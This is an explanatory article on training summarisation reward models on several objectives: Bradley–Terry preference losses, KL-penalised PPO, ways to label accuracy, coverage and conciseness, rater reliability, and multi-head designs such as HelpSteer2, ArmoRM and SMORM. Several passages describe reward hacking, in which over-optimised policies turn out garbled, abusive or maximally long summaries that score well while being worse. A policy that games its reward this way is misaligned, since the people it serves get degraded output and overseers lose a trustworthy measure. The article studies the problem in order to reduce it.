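# Training reward models on several objectives instead of a single quality score

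## Reward models and what it means to train one on several objectives

A reward model gives a numerical score to an output for a given input. Usually the input is a prompt or a document, the output is text from a language model, and the score estimates how good people would judge that text to be. Developers need this score because a language model's basic training, predicting the next word of text that people wrote, does not aim at quality. OpenAI, in a plain-language account of its 2020 work on summarisation, points out that a model trained to predict what a person would say might make up facts when it is unsure. Developers use the reward model to train the language model further, so that its outputs score higher.

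Most reward models learn from judgements of which of two outputs is better overall. A reward model can instead learn several criteria at once, which for a summary might be topic, length, faithfulness to the source and general quality. Whether this helps depends on what the model already learns from the overall judgements, so this section describes the ordinary method first.

### From preference pairs to a score

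Reward models are trained on preference pairs. Each pair consists of two outputs for the same input, with a label on the better one. In summarisation, a labeller reads a document and two summaries of it, then picks the better summary. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for marks out of ten early on, which seem more informative than choices. This worked badly because good labellers used the scale differently, and their marks drifted during training as they adjusted to the changing outputs. Choosing between outputs avoids both problems.

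The reward model itself is normally a language model with a small extra output layer, a head, that produces one number. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of output $y$ on input $x$. The Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons, turns two scores into a probability that the first output is the better one:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

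The Bradley–Terry loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the labeller's actual choice. With $y_w$ for the preferred output and $y_l$ for the other:

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.2 to the summary that the labeller preferred and 0.4 to the other. The gap is 0.8, the preference probability is $\sigma(0.8) = 0.69$, and the loss is $-\log 0.69 = 0.37$. If the scores were swapped, the probability would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Training reduces the loss by raising the preferred summary's score relative to the other's. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude one minus the probability, so it is more than twice as large for the wrongly ranked pair (0.69) as for the correctly ranked one (0.31).

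The loss depends only on the gap between the two scores, so scores of 101.2 and 100.4 would give the same loss as 1.2 and 0.4. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences, and proves that adding any amount that depends only on the prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore means nothing by itself, and the loss does not tie the scores for one document to the scores for another. This is harmless when ranking two summaries of the same article, but it is a nuisance when adding up scores from different models.

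### What the score is for

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-$n$ selection. The language model generates $n$ outputs for the same input, and the system keeps the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model unchanged, but each answer takes $n$ times as much computation to produce.

The other main use is to train the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The standard tool is reinforcement learning, most often with an algorithm called PPO (proximal policy optimisation): the policy writes an output, the reward model scores it, and the algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely in future. Developers also charge the policy for drifting away from the model it started as. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this reward:

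$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

Here $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability of the output under the current policy, and $\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)$ is its probability under the starting model. On average, the logarithm equals the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text the reward model was trained on and discourages the policy from collapsing onto one way of writing. When Ziegler and colleagues rewarded a policy for positive sentiment without this penalty, it produced strings of repeated words.

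The KL divergence also measures both uses on the same scale. Best-of-64 selection moves the output distribution about 3.2 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) from the starting model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter PPO policy of Stiennon and colleagues was 18 nats away, and with their $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty reduced its reward by about 0.9 points per summary. They also report that labellers judged PPO and best-of-$n$ outputs about equally good when their average reward was the same, so distance from the starting model does not measure quality.

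Both methods search for outputs that score well, but a high-scoring output is not always a good one. Reward hacking occurs when a policy raises its reward without doing better at what the reward was meant to measure. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In an example from OpenAI, a 28-year-old asks on Reddit whether he is too old to take up gymnastics, and an over-optimised policy summarises his post as "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", followed by garbled abuse. Stiennon and colleagues trained policies with progressively weaker drift penalties. As the penalty weakened, labellers liked the summaries more at first, then less, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with human preference.

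### How one overall judgement became the standard

Before summarisation researchers trained models on people's choices, they mostly relied on ROUGE, which measures word overlap between a summary and a human-written reference. ROUGE takes little compute and needs no labeller. However, shared words raise the score even when the summary is false, and a good summary that uses different words can score badly.

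Ziegler and colleagues compared the two in 2019. They trained GPT-2, a language model with 774 million parameters, to summarise news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail and Reddit posts from the TL;DR ("too long; didn't read") dataset. Labellers picked the best of four summaries at a time, and the reward model learned from up to 60,000 of these choices, using a four-way version of the loss above. The resulting policy scored lower on ROUGE than a model trained to imitate the reference summaries, but labellers preferred the policy's summaries for 97% of the Reddit posts and 80% of the news articles.

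The policy had mostly learned to copy, which weakens this result as evidence for human judgement over ROUGE. It copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% on news. Labellers preferred its output to the human-written references, by 96% to 4% on Reddit. Their instructions told them to penalise inaccuracy but did not mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. Some labellers may also have used copying as a quick check for accuracy. The researchers concluded that the labellers had rewarded something other than the quality the researchers had in mind.

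They attributed part of the problem to the question labellers were asked. Judging a summary, they wrote, is "both subjective and multidimensional". A labeller may be sure whether each summary is accurate, grammatical or complete, but still have to choose between several that each fail in some way. The researchers themselves agreed with one another on the best of four summaries only about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. They suggested less ambiguous tasks, such as asking labellers to describe a summary's problems or correct them.

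In a 2020 follow-up, Stiennon and colleagues kept the single overall question but improved the labelling. They switched to pairwise comparisons, trained and monitored their labellers closely, and released 64,832 comparisons. On the subset used to check agreement, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, slightly more often than researchers agreed with each other. The results established the method's reputation. Labellers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter policy trained on human feedback to the human references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a purely supervised model ten times the size. ROUGE scores matched labellers' preferences on about 57% of pairs from the supervised models, but on only about 50%, no better than chance, when the summaries came from policies trained on human feedback.

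One overall label per pair is still the default. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) calls Bradley–Terry the most popular choice and regression on attribute ratings less explored. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Bradley–Terry as the most common basis for reward models. Newer designs include reward models that write a critique before giving a score, as *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) describes, and *Rubricon* (2026), which computes rewards by having a language model check an output against a list of written criteria.

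### What one label leaves out

Stiennon and colleagues show two summaries that illustrate the difficulty. A bride-to-be writes that she is anxious about shopping for a wedding dress. Her mother left when she was fourteen, she is afraid of crying in front of her future mother-in-law, and she is having trouble with her bridal party.

- Summary A has her doubting whether to try on dresses, and doubting that the bridal party can get things done.
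- Summary B has her expecting to turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law.

Summary A covers more of the post but contains an error, because she never says she is unsure whether to try on dresses. Summary B is accurate but misses most of the story. Four labellers chose A and three chose B. The example is real but not typical, because the researchers picked it from ten pairs on which labellers had disagreed, to illustrate the trade-off between coverage and accuracy.

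A reward model that trains on one of the four votes for A learns only that A beats B. The reason could equally be that coverage matters more than accuracy, that this particular error is trivial, that longer summaries are better, or that the labeller missed the error. If one of the three labellers who preferred B had drawn the pair instead, the model would have learned the opposite, and most pairs in the dataset went to only one person. Separate questions about accuracy and coverage would have produced steadier answers, namely that B is more accurate and A covers more. The overall preference would then show how this labeller weighs the two.

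A reward model can learn about separate criteria from a single label, because inaccurate summaries lose more often than they win over tens of thousands of pairs. When OpenAI's researchers swapped the roles of the people in reference summaries, their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model preferred the correct version 97% of the time, though it had never been given a label for accuracy. But it also learned an unwanted preference for length. When labellers improved a summary by making it shorter, the model preferred the improved version only 62.6% of the time, against 76.4% for people. According to OpenAI, the policies also converged to the longest length allowed, and adjusting for length cut the larger policy's win rate over the reference summaries from 70% to 65%.

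Wang and colleagues hypothesize that this kind of information loss explains reward hacking in general. Human aims have many dimensions but a scalar reward has only one, so very different outputs can get the same score. A policy trained to maximize that score then drifts towards whichever of those outputs is easiest to produce. This would explain why reward hacking so often takes the form of longer outputs, since adding words is much easier than getting facts right.

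### Three things called "multi-objective"

An objective is one criterion with its own labels that a reward model learns to predict. Training on several objectives means fitting one reward model to several sets of labels, so what it learns from one set can affect how it judges the other objectives. *Make The Most of Prior Data* (2022) does this for summarisation, using preference pairs for topic, length and general quality. It adds the topic and length pairs because a summariser that is still learning often writes text that is off-topic or too short, and because, according to the paper, quality pairs alone were not enough for a good reward model. A program can generate these extra pairs, so they need no labeller.

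The definition concerns how a reward model is trained, so the model can still output a single number. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, train a shared network on overall preferences and attribute ratings together. In one version, they then discard the attribute scores and use only the overall score, so any benefit from the extra objectives has to come through the shared network.

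Other papers use "multi-objective" for a set of separate reward models whose scores somebody combines afterwards. *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) and *Meta-Aligner* (2026) both set the problem up this way, with one reward model per objective and a weighted sum:

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, r_k(x,y), \qquad w_k \ge 0, \quad \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k = 1$$

Each $r_k$ may be an ordinary Bradley–Terry model trained without labels for any other criterion. In that case, training a harmlessness model does not affect the accuracy of the helpfulness model. The weights still determine what the policy learns, and a reward model with several output scores requires the same choice of weights, so work on combining scores is relevant to both designs.

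The term also covers training a policy that can serve users with different priorities. *One Model for All* (2026) objects that the usual procedure commits to one average preference chosen by the developer, and instead trains a single policy that shifts on request, for instance from helpfulness towards conciseness. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) has the same aim, which it describes as tracing the Pareto front, the set of trade-offs at which no objective can improve without another getting worse. Training a new policy for each user's weighting of the objectives would take far too much compute. The paper discusses a shortcut called Rewarded Soup, which trains one policy per objective and averages their parameters according to the user's weighting. This research takes the reward functions as given and tests how well the policy responds to the weighting, so good results are not evidence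 that learning about topic and length makes a reward model better at judging summaries.

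## Defining and labelling the objectives of a good summary

Before a reward model can learn an extra objective, someone has to define that objective and produce labels for it. Summarisation researchers have not agreed on how to do either. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Gooding and Mansoor, 2023) cites a survey that found over 200 variations in terminology across the guidelines researchers gave annotators.

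### Three sets of criteria

Stiennon and colleagues had labellers rate summaries of Reddit posts from 1 to 7 on four axes:

- Coherence is how easy the summary is to understand when read alone. English errors count against it, but less than confusing phrasing does.
- Accuracy is whether the factual content matches the post. A summary with any unsupported statement, however small, can get at most 5, and one with a substantial error gets about 4.
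- Coverage is how much of the important information the summary includes. A summary that lacks one piece needed to understand the situation gets about 4. It should also match the post's purpose, such as asking for advice.
- Overall quality is how well the summary represents the post, taking in the other axes and anything else the labeller considers important.

The researchers used these ratings to evaluate finished policies, but trained the reward model on overall comparisons. The instructions for those comparisons listed six considerations, roughly in order of weight: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. Labellers had to learn through practice how to trade one off against another. For news articles, they were told to care less about flowing sentences, because the reference summaries had started out as bullet points.

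*SummEval* (2020), a benchmark of rated news summaries, uses a different set of four criteria, each scored from 1 to 5. Coherence is how well the sentences fit together into an organised whole, and fluency is the quality of the individual sentences. Consistency is factual agreement with the article. Relevance is how well the summary selects content, and the top score goes to summaries that include all the important points and nothing else. *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics* (2023) reports that the benchmark contains 1,700 summaries from 17 models and that three experts rated each one.

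*Learning to Summarize from LLM-generated Feedback* (Song, Yun and colleagues, 2024) introduces FeedSum, a dataset of 125,000 document–summary pairs rated by a language model. The criteria are faithfulness (agreeing with the document), completeness (including all the key facts) and conciseness (keeping to what matters). A key fact is a short sentence that states one important piece of information. The paper leaves out fluency and coherence because language models already do well on both. This omission is reasonable for ordinary outputs, since a criterion on which every summary scores the same cannot separate good summaries from bad ones. It is riskier when a policy is trained hard against the reward, as OpenAI's garbled gymnastics summary shows.

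One of the Reddit posts illustrates the differences. A 20-year-old writes that he has his first ever date tomorrow, although he had a girlfriend for three years without actually going on dates. He met his date at a festival, and they are cycling to the beach. He is nervous and a bit scared, and he wants tips. His own summary begins "First date after 3 years in a relationship, going to the beach, terrified", then asks what to bring and what to do. The scores in this table illustrate how the definitions apply and did not come from labellers. The completeness score assumes five key facts: it is his first ever date, it is at the beach, he already knows the girl a little, he is nervous, and he wants advice.

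| What the score measures | Stiennon and colleagues, 1–7 | *SummEval*, 1–5 | Song and colleagues, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the source | accuracy: 4 | consistency: 2 | faithfulness: 50 |
| Important content included | coverage: 4 | relevance: 4 | completeness: 60 |
| Unimportant content left out | no separate axis | part of relevance | conciseness: 100 |
| Well-formed sentences | part of coherence | fluency: 3 | none |
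| Easy to follow as a whole | coherence: 6 | coherence: 4 | none |
| Overall | 4 | none | average: 70 |

Accuracy, consistency and faithfulness mean nearly the same thing, but they are scored differently. Faithfulness is the percentage of sentences without errors. In one example, a two-sentence summary has one sentence that is wrong about a man's dating history, so its faithfulness is 50%, and a second error in that sentence would not lower the score further. Relevance combines completeness with conciseness, so a padded summary and an incomplete one can get the same score.

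"Coherence" is the word most likely to mislead. The sentence fragments in this summary are clear, so they lower its score only a little on the Reddit coherence axis, but they would lower it more under a separate fluency criterion. Fluency and coherence scores can diverge completely. *Towards a Unified Multi-Dimensional Evaluator for Text Generation* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reproduces a three-sentence summary about the footballer Harry Kane that experts gave the highest possible score for fluency and the lowest for coherence. Each sentence reads well, but the summary jumps from award nominations to an awards ceremony to "a new animation".

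The criteria can also rank the same summaries differently. OpenAI's 6.7-billion-parameter policy summarised the dating post more accurately than the man did, saying that this was his first ever date and including his nerves and his request for tips. Its summary would score 100% for faithfulness and 80% for completeness. However, it ended with a separate "Thanks!", which contains no key fact, so it would score 75% for conciseness, compared with 100% for the man's own summary. A reward model trained on conciseness alone would learn to prefer the man's inaccurate summary.

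### Ratings by people

The most direct way to get labels is to have people rate each summary on each axis. However, good labellers use the same scale differently, a problem Ziegler and colleagues had with marks out of ten. Stiennon and colleagues tried to limit this by describing what scores of 1, 4 and 7 mean and giving labellers rated examples with explanations. They first rated a small set themselves to find points of confusion, then tried the instructions on a few labellers before hiring more. For the comparisons, labellers also wrote what they took each summary to mean before they saw the post, which exposed ambiguities that someone who had already read it would miss.

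Careful human ratings are expensive. Song and colleagues cite a cost of over $30,000, or about $15 per summary, to rate 2,025 summaries for faithfulness, completeness and conciseness. At that rate, human labels for all of FeedSum would have cost about $1.9 million.

Replacing experts with cheaper crowd workers can make the labels worse. Gooding and Mansoor used only the expert ratings from the SummEval data because researchers consider its crowd-sourced ratings less reliable. They also cite earlier findings that crowd workers' judgements of summaries did not correlate with experts'.

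### Ratings and fact checks by a language model

A language model can do the rating instead. The usual prompt contains the article, the summary, the definition of one criterion and a scale. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of LLM-based Evaluations under Perturbations* (2024) includes such prompts for SummEval's four criteria, and the model scores each criterion separately from 1 to 5.

A more detailed method has the language model check the summary piece by piece. Faithfulness is the share of summary sentences without a factual error, completeness is the share of key facts that appear in the summary, and conciseness is the share of summary sentences that contain a key fact. A person or a model still has to choose the key facts, which affects the scores. If the bicycle ride counted as a sixth key fact in the dating post, the completeness of the man's summary would fall from 60% to 50%.

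Song and colleagues compared four ways of producing labels with Llama 3 models. They measured the rank correlation between the labels and a human score that combines the three criteria, both across individual summaries and across the average scores of summarisation systems.

| Label | Rater | Individual summaries | Whole systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overall rating | 8 billion parameters | 0.358 | 0.800 |
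| One overall rating | 70 billion parameters | 0.470 | 0.833 |
| Three ratings, averaged | 70 billion parameters | 0.589 | 0.783 |
| Sentence and key-fact percentages, averaged | 70 billion parameters | 0.649 | 0.983 |

The column for individual summaries matters more for a reward model, which has to rank two outputs for the same document. Separate criteria and finer checks both improve agreement in that column. Moving from one rating to three has a built-in advantage, though, because the human score combines those same three criteria. The system-level figures cover only nine systems, so 0.983 means a ranking with two neighbours swapped, and the drop from 0.833 to 0.783 is tiny.

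To turn scores into preference pairs, Song and colleagues required the preferred summary to average at least 4 out of 5, or 80%, and the rejected summary to score at least one point, or 20 percentage points, lower. The two summaries of the dating post, at 85% and 70%, would not make a pair because their scores are only 15 percentage points apart.

The type of label also changed which summaries were rejected. Older, smaller summarisers such as BART and Pegasus produced 81% of the rejected summaries under the three coarse ratings, but only 31% under the sentence and key-fact checks. A reward model trained on the coarse labels could therefore get most pairs right by recognising the style of an old system, which would be little use for choosing between two outputs of a modern policy.

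*Play Favorites* (2025) found that language models' ratings correlated more closely with human ratings on criteria where the human annotators agreed with one another. Automatic ratings therefore tend to be least reliable on the criteria where human labels are also unreliable.

### Pairs built by a program

A program can avoid rating altogether by taking a good summary and spoiling it in a known way. The topic and length pairs in *Make The Most of Prior Data* are also program-made. Zhong and colleagues used this method for UniEval, a model that scores text on several criteria, because human scores on a large scale were unaffordable. They treated human-written reference summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles as good and applied a different rule for each SummEval criterion:

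- For coherence, the program searches for a similar summary of another article and uses one of its sentences to replace a sentence in the reference.
- For consistency, it substitutes an antonym, edits a number, replaces a named entity or prunes part of a sentence.
- For fluency, it picks a random span, five words long on average, and repeats, deletes or shuffles it.
- For relevance, it replaces several sentences with foreign ones instead of a single sentence.

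This gave them 30,000 examples per criterion, half good and half spoiled. The program controls exactly what changes, so the labels are certain in that sense. But a model can predict them from any reliable sign of the change, even one that has little to do with the criterion.

The problem is clearest in the rules for coherence and relevance, which both insert foreign sentences. Such a sentence is usually off-topic and unsupported by the article as well as out of place, so a model could do well on either set by spotting text that does not belong to the article. The results are consistent with this. The version of UniEval trained only on relevance examples correlated with experts' coherence scores at 0.543, almost the same as the 0.546 for the version trained on coherence examples. However, coherence and relevance do overlap, so the inserted sentences may not fully explain the similarity.

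The flaws in the fluency examples are easier to spot. In one corrupted summary, a body is "discovered at Cheltenham College at Cheltenham College", and a model can catch every such case by looking for repeated phrases. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that deleting an unimportant span may leave a perfectly fluent sentence, which the program still labels as bad.

The reference summaries used as good examples are also of doubtful quality. Labellers working for Stiennon and colleagues preferred the first three sentences of a news article to its CNN/Daily Mail reference summary. A model trained to tell references from damaged copies learns to detect the damage, such as a shuffled span. Modern language models make quite different mistakes, such as adding a plausible detail that the article never mentions.

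### How reliable the labels are

Reliability is the share of the variation in a set of ratings that comes from real differences between the outputs, with the rest coming from the raters. If a single rater has reliability $R_1$, the Spearman–Brown formula predicts the reliability of the average of $k$ raters:

$$R_k = \frac{k R_1}{1 + (k-1) R_1}$$

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) reports rater reliability for HelpSteer2, a public dataset in which several people rated each chatbot answer on helpfulness and four other attributes. For helpfulness, the average of three raters has a reliability of 0.73. The estimates for a single rater vary with the method: 0.48 from the formula above applied to all raters, 0.62 from comparing one annotator with the others, and 0.78 from only the three ratings that the dataset keeps per answer. The last figure is inflated because HelpSteer2 keeps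 the three ratings that agree most out of three to five. The other two estimates imply that about 40% to 50% of the variation in one person's helpfulness ratings is noise.

A coarse scale loses information as well. Among 6,667 HelpSteer2 pairs in which people expressed a preference, the preferred answer had the higher helpfulness rating in 82% and the lower rating in 2%. In the remaining 16%, the two answers had equal ratings even though people preferred one of them.

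Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers agreed on 72% of the training comparisons of summaries' overall quality. Taking the majority choice of three labellers raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. Researchers who discussed a comparison agreed about 95% of the time. Much of the disagreement therefore did not come from fixed differences in taste.

Splitting the overall question into criteria does not guarantee better agreement between annotators. *Beyond N-Grams* (2025), a study of summaries in several languages, had annotators use SummEval's four criteria, and their agreement was close to zero. They struggled to tell the criteria apart, so the study kept only coherence and consistency. The annotators were crowd workers, and some languages had very few of them, so the result is better evidence of the need for careful training and recruitment than of flaws in the four definitions.

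Keeping only the pairs on which labellers agree can change what the reward model learns. Gooding and Mansoor trained one reward model on 2,000 overall comparisons with the highest agreement and another on 2,000 with a wide range of agreement, then compared the models' scores with SummEval's expert ratings. The high-agreement model's scores correlated more with consistency (0.75 against 0.35). The mixed model's scores correlated more with relevance (0.74 against 0.51), and it predicted held-out preferences more accurately. They trained only one model per dataset, so some of the difference could be chance. Still, it makes sense that people would agree more easily about an obvious falsehood than about which details matter.

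### Correlated ratings and the halo effect

Ratings on different criteria usually rise and fall together, partly because a capable writer tends to do well on all of them. The halo effect also contributes, in which a labeller's general impression, or their view of one criterion, affects their marks on the others. For example, a labeller who has just caught a false statement may also mark the summary down for coherence, even if it reads well.

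A high correlation between trait scores is not enough to establish a halo effect. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tested for the effect in student essays scored by twelve language models. The raw correlations between traits ranged from 0.48 to 0.79, but most of that came from real differences in writing ability. After statistical adjustment for each essay's overall level, the average remaining correlation was 0.26. This was higher than a pooled human baseline of about 0.15, but when the models and people scored the same essays on the same traits, the models' correlation was lower. It is unclear how far these findings apply to summaries.

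Whatever causes the correlation, it reduces how much extra ratings can add. Suppose an output has $K$ ratings, each with variance 1, and every pair of ratings has correlation $\rho$. The share of their total variance that lies along their average is

$$\frac{1 + (K-1)\rho}{K}$$

With five ratings and a correlation of 0.6, this comes to 0.68, so the average alone captures 68% of the variation. The other 32% comes from differences among the five ratings.

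Much of that 32% may be noise. If each rating has a reliability of 0.73, like the three-rater average for HelpSteer2, then 0.27 of its variance is error. If errors on different criteria are independent, another 0.60 is real variation shared with the other ratings, and the remaining 0.13 is real variation specific to the criterion. Each rating then has about twice as much error variance as real variance of its own. If there is a halo, some of the shared 0.60 is also error, and the criteria differ more than their ratings suggest. Averaging over more raters reduces the independent errors but not a halo that all the raters share.

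Li and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Inter-dimension Dependence for Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text*, looked for this leakage directly in language-model ratings of summaries and other text. In one example, Llama 3.3 was rating a summary's relevance but wrote that it is "somewhat disjointed and lacks a clear narrative flow", which is a point about coherence. To measure the effect, they split the texts by whether the human score on the target criterion was close to or far from the scores on the other criteria. A rater that judges each criterion separately should be about equally accurate on both groups.

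When a language model wrote a short analysis and then rated consistency on SummEval, the correlation with human scores differed between the groups by 0.12 to 0.22, depending on the model. For FactScore, which splits a summary into small claims and counts how many the article supports, the difference was only 0.05 to 0.06 and not statistically significant. Li and Chaturvedi chose FactScore to test their measure because they expected little leakage from it, so the result is less surprising than an independent finding would be. They also reduced leakage in ordinary ratings by having a model delete remarks about other criteria from the analysis before rating again. This could help most with criteria such as coherence, which depends on the whole summary and so cannot be checked one claim at a time.

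## Training one model on several objectives

Developers with labels for several criteria can train one reward model on them in four main ways. All four start from a pretrained language model, but they differ in what a training example contains and what the model outputs.

| Design | One training example | Loss | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled pairs | two outputs and the better one on some criterion | Bradley–Terry | one score |
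| Rating heads | one output and its attribute ratings | squared error | one score per attribute |
| Preference and rating heads | either a pair with an overall preference or one output with ratings | Bradley–Terry plus squared error | an overall score and one score per attribute |
| Criterion in the input | output, criterion in words and the right answer | usually cross-entropy on the answer | one score for that criterion |

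Datasets rarely have a label for every criterion on every output, so each design also needs a way to cope with gaps.

### Pooling the preference pairs

The simplest design combines the preference pairs for all the objectives into one training set and trains the model to output a single score, using the Bradley–Terry loss. Pairs labeled for accuracy have the same format as pairs labeled for conciseness, so the training code for an ordinary reward model works unchanged.

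The weak point is that the model cannot tell which criterion a label refers to. When criteria disagree about a pair, the model learns a compromise that depends on how many labels of each kind the training set contains. In the example of the dating post, the summary by OpenAI's policy wins on faithfulness and completeness, while the man's own summary wins on conciseness. Suppose the training set contains this pair three times, once for each criterion. Writing $g$ for the policy summary's score minus the man's, the total loss is

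$$-2\log\sigma(g) - \log\sigma(-g)$$

This is smallest when $\sigma(g) = 2/3$, which gives a gap of 0.69 in favour of the policy's summary. If the conciseness label appeared three times instead of once, the minimum would be at $\sigma(g) = 2/5$, a gap of −0.41, and the model would score the man's inaccurate summary higher. A developer who generates conciseness labels with a program, at almost no cost, could get this result without deciding that conciseness matters more than accuracy.

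Pooling is safer when the two outputs differ only on the criterion in question. If two summaries are equally good except that one is off-topic, the overall-quality label would agree with the topic label. Pairs that always favour the longer summary are riskier, because they can strengthen the preference for length that reward models already learn from overall judgements.

Turning ratings into pairs also loses information. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (Wang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) points out that two answers with scores of 1 and 5 produce the same label as two answers with scores of 2 and 3. Ties produce no label. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) converted its helpfulness ratings into pairs for one experiment and discarded every pair with equal ratings, which left 7,221 pairs, about 71% of the training set.

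Missing labels cause no technical problem because each pair needs only one label. However, an objective with few pairs has little influence on the score. Developers can correct for this by weighting each objective's pairs in the loss, which at least makes the trade-off between objectives deliberate.

### One head per attribute

Attribute ratings allow a model to keep the criteria apart. The network reads the prompt and the answer and produces a long list of numbers, the feature vector $f(x,y)$, at the last token of the answer. Each attribute $k$ has its own head, a set of weights $w_k$ that turns the feature vector into one predicted rating. Training minimises the squared difference between the predictions and the actual ratings $r_k$:

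$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(w_k^\top f(x,y) - r_k\big)^2$$

Suppose an answer has ratings of 3 for helpfulness, 4 for correctness, 4 for coherence, 2 for complexity and 2 for verbosity, and the model predicts 3.2, 3.5, 3.9, 1.8 and 2.4. The loss is the sum of squared errors, 0.04 + 0.25 + 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.50. Half of it comes from correctness, so the next update changes the correctness head most. The update also changes the shared network, which affects the predictions of every other head.

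Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HELPSTEER*, built a model of this kind on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. It predicted nine attributes: the five above, from their own dataset, and quality, humour, toxicity and creativity, from Open Assistant, a dataset of chatbot conversations by volunteers. They rescaled the Open Assistant ratings to their own range of 0 to 4. They found that regression worked better than an earlier method in which a language model generated the ratings. For HelpSteer2, they trained five heads on models with 70 billion and 340 billion parameters.

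Wang, Dong and colleagues argue for this design over the Bradley–Terry loss partly because its scores mean the same thing across prompts. Bradley–Terry scores are comparable only within a prompt, but a regression model is trained to match the rating itself.

They also argue that reward models, which tend to mistake length for quality, can learn to tell the two apart if they also have to predict verbosity. This is plausible, but the design does not guarantee it, because the helpfulness head reads the same features as the verbosity head and can still use length wherever length predicts helpfulness. Verbosity and helpfulness have a correlation of only 0.06 in the HelpSteer2 data, compared with 0.26 in the original HelpSteer, so the newer data does little to teach a model to confuse them, even without the verbosity objective.

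The qualities that the heads predict also overlap. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.943, and their ratings vary the most. A model that predicted the average rating for every answer would have an expected loss of about 4.7, and these two attributes would account for 68% of it. Coherence would account for only 9%, since the average answer scores 3.64 out of 4. Most of the early training signal therefore reflects something close to a single quantity.

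Developers could even out the contributions by dividing each attribute's ratings by their standard deviation, but this would amplify noise, because annotators agreed much less about coherence (0.43 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement) than about helpfulness (0.79).

Squared error has another drawback for ranking. A model can reduce its loss by learning that answers to hard questions tend to get low ratings, which does not help it choose between two answers to the same question. It cannot reduce the Bradley–Terry loss this way, because that loss depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. Regression makes scores comparable across prompts, and this drawback is part of the tradeoff.

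#### Merging datasets with different ratings

The attribute design can combine many datasets that each cover only some of the attributes. Wang, Xiong and colleagues did this for ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 objectives from eight datasets. They rescaled all ratings to between 0 and 1 and converted "safe" and "unsafe" labels to 1 and 0. They kept similar objectives separate, such as helpfulness in two datasets, because the raters and instructions differed. For example, people rated the answers in the HelpSteer dataset, while GPT-4 rated those in UltraFeedback.

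Each HelpSteer example has ratings for only five of the 19 objectives. By the dataset sizes that the researchers list, only about 17% of all the possible ratings exist. They leave the missing ones out of the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} m_k\big(w_k^\top f(x,y) - r_k\big)^2, \qquad m_k = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if the rating exists}\\ 0 & \text{if it does not}\end{cases}$$

Filling the missing ratings with zeros would teach the model that all the programming examples are unsafe, because none of them has a safety rating.

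ArmoRM does not test whether learning one objective helps with another, though. It freezes the network from an existing Bradley–Terry reward model and trains only the final linear layer, which a single CPU can do. The loss then splits into 19 separate regressions, so at this stage training on one objective, such as code style, can neither help nor harm another, such as truthfulness. HelpSteer2's models are different because training also changes the shared network. To combine its 19 scores into one reward, ArmoRM uses a separate small network called the gating layer.

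### Preferences and ratings together

Detailed ratings are harder to collect than overall preferences, so a reward model that learns only from ratings misses most of the available data. SMORM, the design that Zhang and colleagues proposed, trains on both. It attaches a preference head with weights $w_S$ and several rating heads with weights $W_M$ to the same network:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{pairs}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(w_S^\top(f(x,y_w) - f(x,y_l))\big)\Big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{rated}}\Big[\big\lVert W_M^\top f(x,y) - r\big\rVert^2\Big]$$

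Here $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the relevant dataset, and $r$ is the list of ratings for one output. Each preference pair contributes only to the first average and each rated output only to the second, so the two datasets need not share any prompts or answers. In one set-up, the researchers combined 400,000 examples from a human preference dataset with 240,000 answers that GPT-4 had rated on several attributes. In another, they used 40,000 preference examples and about 20,000 human-rated answers from HelpSteer2.

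An experiment on reward hacking instead used only the HelpSteer2 examples that also appeared in the preference data. Training the rating heads therefore added new labels but no new text, so extra text cannot explain an improvement over a model trained on the preferences alone.

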